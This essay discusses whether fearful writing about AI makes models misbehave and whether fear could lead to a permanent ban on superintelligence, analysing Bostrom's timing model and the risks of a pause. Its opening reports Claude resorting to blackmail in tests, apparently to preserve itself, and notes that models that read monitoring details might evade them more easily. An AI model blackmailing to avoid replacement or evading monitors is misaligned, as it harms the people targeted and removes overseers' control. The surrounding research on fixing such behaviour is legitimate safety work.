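Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic believes the blackmail originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. A related test offers some support, because Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a different name, as if it were playing a typical fictional AI rather than itself. But Anthropic didn't train a model without such text to see whether the blackmail disappeared. Good stories could fix the problem even if bad stories didn't cause it.

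In another of Anthropic's successful remedies, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which Claude gave careful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas. The conversations included no stories about AI behaving well or badly. Training on 3 million tokens of them improved the model's results on the blackmail test and two similar ones as much as about 85 million tokens of practice on scenarios resembling the tests. Even if fearful text contributed to the blackmail, later training could largely make up for it.

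Later training can also undo good lessons. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading ships. The model then followed the charter 90% of the time when it conflicted with profit. When 2% of the examples in later training favored profit, that fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. The last few thousand examples a model learns from may therefore matter more than the frightening or reassuring text it was trained on before post-training.

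Nobody knows how these effects change in the largest models. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested training a model from the start on descriptions of its intended character, and found some benefits at 3 billion parameters that did not appear at 1.7 billion. Results from small models could therefore underestimate or overestimate the effects in larger ones.

### Fewer warnings, filtered data or better stories?

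Even if frightening text makes AI more dangerous, withholding one essay would do little to help, because a single essay is a tiny part of a model's training data. A 3,000-token essay would be about one part in 180 million of the text that Tice and colleagues used. They added the equivalent of nearly two million such essays about bad AI, and misalignment rose by only six percentage points in the situations those documents covered. A famous warning has more influence because other people copy and discuss it. But persuading everyone to stop publishing warnings would be impossible, and the public would lose useful information about AI if they did stop.

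There is a better case for keeping a few technical details private, such as exactly how a company monitors its models, because a model that had read them might evade the monitoring more easily. But this secrecy has a drawback too, because independent researchers can't look for flaws in safeguards they know nothing about.

Filtering puts the burden on AI companies, which can leave text out of training without stopping anyone from reading it. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, filtering helped much less than adding examples of AI behaving well. A model that knows nothing about AI risk would also be less useful to safety researchers, or to a legislator asking whether a warning is credible. Filtering out only text about evading safeguards would avoid most of that loss.

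A company could also keep the frightening text but teach the model that misbehavior belongs to a special, labelled context. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested this by teaching models the distinction before training them on bad advice. The method cut the rate of risky advice outside that context from 49% to 21% in a model with 120 billion parameters, but it didn't work reliably in models with 30 billion or 550 billion. Telling the model during training that it was supposed to give bad advice worked better.

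Adding more examples of AI behaving well is the most promising of these remedies, though OpenAI's results suggest it won't always work. It also takes fairly little training. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the examples only in the last tenth of the model's initial training, though average scores on general ability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. Many of their most useful documents described an AI that considered doing something harmful and decided against it. Writing such a document requires thinking about what an AI might do wrong, and the people who publish warnings have already done much of that thinking.

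## Whether fear could stop advanced AI from ever being built

People could undo much of the harm that fear of AI might do, for example by repealing a bad law or building a cancelled data center somewhere else. But the strongest claim about the fear is that it could cause an existential catastrophe by itself, by leading to a permanent ban on advanced AI. The best-known person to raise this possibility is Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did a lot to make people worry about AI.

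### Bostrom's worry about too much fear

In a late 2023 interview with the online magazine UnHerd, Bostrom said it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI. He had recently begun to worry that concern about its dangers could go too far. He said AI might become so stigmatized that nobody could say anything good about it, and that this might lead to a permanent ban, which he called a "permafrost". He thought this was unlikely, but more likely than it had seemed a year earlier.

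Bostrom thought AI was more dangerous than most people realized, and that people should ideally be slightly more concerned than they were at the time. But he feared that concern would keep rising past the ideal because people copy each other. His view was easy to oversimplify. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* had a headline that ended "They're Going Too Far", though the article reported that Bostrom still found concern too low.

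Bostrom had long considered what humanity would lose by not building AI. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), he asked whether people should speed up or slow down work on superintelligence, and concluded that the total risk to humanity would probably be lowest if they built it soon but with great care. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, notes that Bostrom called AI a bigger threat to human existence than climate change in 2019. These views are consistent, because people can lose a great deal by giving up a technology even if it is very dangerous.

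Bostrom's latest paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), is mostly about what would be lost by waiting. He lists a permanent ban last among fourteen ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, but doesn't estimate how likely such a ban is.

### What the claim assumes

Bostrom's claim has three premises:

1. Humanity can't have the best possible future without superintelligence.
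2. Fear could lead to a ban on superintelligence that lasts forever.
3. Other dangers to civilization will continue during a ban.

If a ban lasted forever and the best futures need superintelligence, fear would have kept humanity from achieving most of what it might have, even if nobody died. Other dangers would continue during a ban, so even a temporary one could become permanent in effect. For example, an engineered virus could kill everyone in year forty of a fifty-year ban.

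Nobody can test whether the best futures need superintelligence. Ordinary AI and human scientists might eventually cure most diseases, and plenty of people would be content with a world like today's but healthier and richer. If humanity could do 90% as well without superintelligence, a permanent ban would be a great loss but much less bad than extinction. Bostrom expects superintelligence to bring far larger benefits, including an end to aging. If he is right, a world without it might achieve only a small fraction of what was possible.

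"Forever" is also a demanding standard. Bostrom told UnHerd that even the total collapse of civilization might not be an existential catastrophe, because another civilization might rise hundreds or thousands of years later. By the same reasoning, a hundred-year ban on advanced AI would not be one either, as long as people survive it.

### Whether AI should come before other dangers

Bostrom would like superintelligence to arrive before any radical revolution in biotechnology. Suppose that synthetic biology, molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and superintelligence each have a 10% chance of destroying humanity when they arrive. If AI comes last, people have to survive all three, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so the total risk is about 27%. If AI comes first and people survive it, it might then protect them from the other two, which would leave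 a total risk of 10%.

These percentages are invented, and small changes to the assumptions can reverse the answer:

| Assumptions | Total risk if AI comes last | Total risk if AI comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Each danger is 10%, and AI removes the other two | 27% | 10% |
| The same, but AI only halves the other two | 27% | 19% |
| The same as the first case, but other precautions cut biology and nanotechnology to 2% each | 14% | 10% |
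| AI removes the other two, but is 30% risky if it comes first and 5% risky if it comes last | 23% | 30% |

The argument fails if waiting would make AI much safer, and Bostrom acknowledges that people need time to prepare for it. AI could also make the other dangers worse before it is advanced enough to remove them, for example by helping terrorists design a virus.

The benefit of building superintelligence first may also be fairly small. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. If superintelligence came first and eliminated the risk from engineered pandemics, the combined risk would fall from 13% to 10%. Waiting would still be better if it cut the risk from AI to below about 7%.

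### Bostrom's timing model

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom sets aside future generations and asks what would be best for people already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to prevent most of those deaths. He therefore compares building it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will soon die without the operation, and rejects the popular comparison to Russian roulette.

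#### Now or never

In the simplest version of the model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never do. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, their chance of dying would stay at about 0.07% a year, and they would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it increases average life expectancy when

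(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true if *x* is below about 97%. If people would have only 60 years left after a successful launch, instead of 1,400, the limit falls to 33%.

The general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be how good a year of life is in each case. Launching is then better than never launching when

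*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If people had 60 years left and those years were twice as good as life today, for example, the limit would be 67%.

The 97% figure assumes that a year of life a thousand years from now is worth as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and in other versions of the model Bostrom discounts future years by 3% a year. Applying that discount here lowers the limit from 97% to about 44%. That is still a huge risk to accept, but the drop shows how much the result depends on people living for centuries, which nobody has ever done.

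#### How long to wait

Safety research could reduce the risk, so a delay might save more lives than it costs. Suppose the risk is *p*₀ today and safety research reduces it by a fraction *g* every year. Writing *r* for −ln(1 − *g*), the average person gets the most years of life if the launch happens after

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

years, or immediately if *t* is zero or less. This amounts to waiting until the risk falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*). After that, the deaths during another year of waiting would cost more than the extra safety would gain. The table applies the formula with Bostrom's life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years.

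| Risk of launching today | Research cuts risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months | Wait 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 1.7 years |
| 80% | Wait 14 years | Wait 14 years | Wait 4.6 years | Wait 1.9 years |
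| Risk at which to stop waiting | 69% | 19% | 3.4% | 1% |

Long delays make sense only if the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting gains little, and if it is very fast, people don't need to wait long. But under the model, when research reduces the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when there is still a 19% chance that the AI will kill everyone.

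Other assumptions change the dates but not the general pattern. Discounting future years by 3% lengthens the wait in the 20% row from eight months to 2.6 years. Caution also lengthens the wait, since few people would accept a coin flip that could either double their remaining years or end their life. The best launch date is earlier if life afterward would be much better, or if the poor, the old and the sick deserve extra weight.

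Bostrom's more realistic model has two stages. In the first, superintelligence isn't yet possible, so safety researchers have to work on weaker systems. In the second, they have a superintelligent system that they can test directly and use in their research. He expects very fast safety progress for the first few weeks or months of this stage, fast progress for about another year, and much slower progress after that. He summarizes the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In most of his scenarios, the best plan includes a pause in the second stage, often of months or a few years. In some, it also makes sense to hurry through the first stage.

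He adds tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail than a safe one. People then do better if they launch early when the system keeps passing and wait when it keeps failing, rather than fixing a date in advance. Testing helps only if whoever controls the system is willing to act on the results.

This plan is quite close to what some worried people want. Bostrom's model offers support for a short pause just before the most dangerous step, but little for a thirty-year pause starting now.

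### Objections to the model

#### It counts only people alive today

Many readers objected to a calculation that gives no weight to future generations. Someone who cares at all about those generations should be less willing to gamble with extinction. The essay *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease*, which quotes Bostrom's surgery comparison, says that whether the gamble is worth taking depends enormously on how much you care about people who don't exist yet.

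The model's best launch date is very sensitive to how much people would sacrifice for later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and research reduces it by 10% a year, the best launch date for people alive today is in 9.4 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 6%.

Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people as a complete view of ethics. He wanted to work out what one part of a more complicated view would imply, and he had originally planned to analyze future generations too. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people in the distant future. They do, but spending less on future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

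The permafrost argument and the timing model therefore support each other less than they seem to. Never building superintelligence is an existential catastrophe mainly because of what countless future people would lose. But if future people matter that much, a delay does little harm by comparison. In another 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If only people alive today matter, however, a hundred-year delay is nearly as bad as a permanent ban, because almost all of them would die before it ended. Anyone who opposes a permanent ban for the sake of the distant future, and a ten-year pause because people alive today would die during it, needs to explain how much weight each concern deserves.

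#### It assumes extreme life extension

Nobody knows whether superintelligence would let people live 1,400 years, or whether everyone would get the treatment. Bostrom calls the figure conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill healthy 20-year-olds. But the model leaves out futures worse than death, such as one in which a few people use AI to rule everyone else permanently.

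Bostrom's paper also gives no probability that medicine will greatly extend life without superintelligence. But he thinks that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI, since most people alive today could expect to live that long. When critics raised this point, he agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good way to make waiting more attractive. He also agreed about cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, but noted that hardly anyone signs up for it.

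#### It seems to approve of mass killing

In a footnote, Bostrom says the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One critic concluded that, in the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is exactly as good as the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, yet the gamble is arguably worse, because the surviving 3% in the second option could at least have descendants.

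Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only that launching would increase life expectancy under those assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, even if the numbers are the same, and that some people care about how unequal the outcomes are as well as about everyone's chances. These replies are reasonable, but they are also reasons not to decide by life expectancy alone. The paper says its analysis doesn't support any particular policy.

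### How a pause could backfire

A pause can go wrong even if it is a good idea in principle. Some of the fourteen problems Bostrom lists could arise even if a campaign for a pause failed. If calls for a pause are ignored and no disaster follows, the public may ignore the next warning. Leading AI companies might unite against the campaign and push aside their own safety researchers. A campaign can also encourage extremists or intensify rivalry between states. But Bostrom notes that it might increase funding for safety research, as a more acceptable alternative to stopping.

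If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to stop again when it would do more good. AI forecasters still disagree about whether 2026 is too early. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) takes its subtitle from the discussion: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

Several of the other problems Bostrom describes come from a pause that doesn't cover everyone. Research might move to less careful companies, less cooperative countries or secret laboratories. A national security exemption might move it into the military, with less public oversight and more emphasis on weapons. A badly designed rule could also slow useful products and keep safety teams busy with paperwork while dangerous research continued.

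A pause could also make the later transition more sudden. Suppose governments forbid companies to train more powerful models, but chips and software keep improving so that the same money buys twice as much effective computing power every year. After five years, a company could afford 32 times as much. If the pause then ended, AI might advance so suddenly that people had no time to learn from the systems in between. During the pause, the world would still face the dangers of existing AI, and perhaps a recession that made people more hostile to each other.

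The possible problems with a pause can't all happen together. A pause can't both drive research into secret laboratories and stop superintelligence forever, and it can't give careless countries a lead if it stops development everywhere. Strict enforcement makes cheating less likely, but makes it more likely that a ban becomes permanent or requires an authoritarian government to maintain it. The number of possible problems is therefore a poor guide to how likely any one pause is to fail.

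How likely a pause is to become permanent depends heavily on who imposes it. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leaders are only a few months ahead, and it may not be clear who they are. A government moratorium could last much longer. He thinks it would be more likely to become permanent if it came from a political movement that stigmatized superintelligence than if officials adopted it for practical reasons. This is where public fear matters most to his argument. A worldwide ban would be the hardest to escape, since no country could continue the work and show that it was safe.

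### How likely is a permanent ban?

#### Earlier bans

Countries have often restricted useful technologies, but they have usually changed their minds within a few decades:

| Technology | Restriction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Psychedelic drugs in medicine | Strict US law in 1970 | Research on people nearly stopped, then resumed in the 1990s |
| Civilian supersonic flight over land | US ban in 1973 | President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025 |
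| Nuclear power in Sweden | Decision in 1980 to close all reactors by 2010 | Parliament voted in 2010 to allow replacement reactors |
| Cloning human babies | Bans in dozens of countries from the late 1990s | No confirmed case |

The ban on cloning babies has lasted, but few people want a cloned baby, and no country would gain much power by producing one. Superintelligence, by contrast, could be worth trillions of dollars and decide wars. Stigma also failed to stop a scientist in China from creating the first gene-edited babies in 2018, though he went to prison and others didn't rush to copy him.

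A ban would need to be extraordinarily stable to last forever. If it had a 10% chance of collapsing in each decade, it would have about a 35% chance of lasting a century, but only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. A permanent ban would have to become harder to overturn over time.

AI itself might make a permanent ban on more advanced AI possible. Bostrom told UnHerd that a powerful regime could use AI to learn what each citizen was thinking and planning, and perhaps make itself impossible to overthrow. Governments could use the same methods to enforce the ban. They couldn't enforce earlier bans this way, so history may make a permanent one look less likely than it is.

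#### Endless postponement

A ban could also last because people keep putting off its end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who resolves to go in but balks at the cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, the danger is immediate and the benefits are still in the future, so people choose a later date. Even without this inconsistency, the people in charge may always be fairly young and healthy, with good reason to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless one country or international body controlled the decision.

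The simple version of the timing model doesn't produce endless delay, though one critic thought that running it again each year might always result in another three-year wait. The level of risk acceptable for launch stays the same, and safety research keeps lowering the actual risk toward it. The delay would become endless only if research stalled or people kept demanding a lower risk.

#### What campaigners want

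Even the most drastic well-known proposal for stopping advanced AI is meant to be temporary. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, on the computing facilities that support it and on research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that their proposed treaty has no end date, but that they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually. They suggest first creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity do it safely. Since those people would have to be born, grow up and learn the field, the ban would presumably last for decades. It could continue much longer if governments couldn't agree that the geniuses had solved the safety problem.

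Other proposals have a clearer end point. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Someone can check, at least roughly, whether a company's security is good enough, so this pause would be much harder to prolong than a ban that lasts until superintelligence is "safe".

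#### The odds today

There is little sign of a worldwide ban at present, since Trump opposes global rules and the American public would rather slow AI than stop it. Public opinion could change quickly after a disaster, but a ban would still require at least the United States and China to agree, and a way to detect violations.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a worldwide ban on advanced AI, a 25% chance that such a ban works, and a 10% chance that a working ban becomes permanent. The chance of losing superintelligence forever in this way is then 0.5%. If the fear behind the ban also reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9%, it would prevent more danger than it created, assuming the two outcomes are equally bad. But someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at only 0.1% should conclude the opposite, because even eliminating that risk wouldn't offset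 a 0.5% chance of permanent loss.
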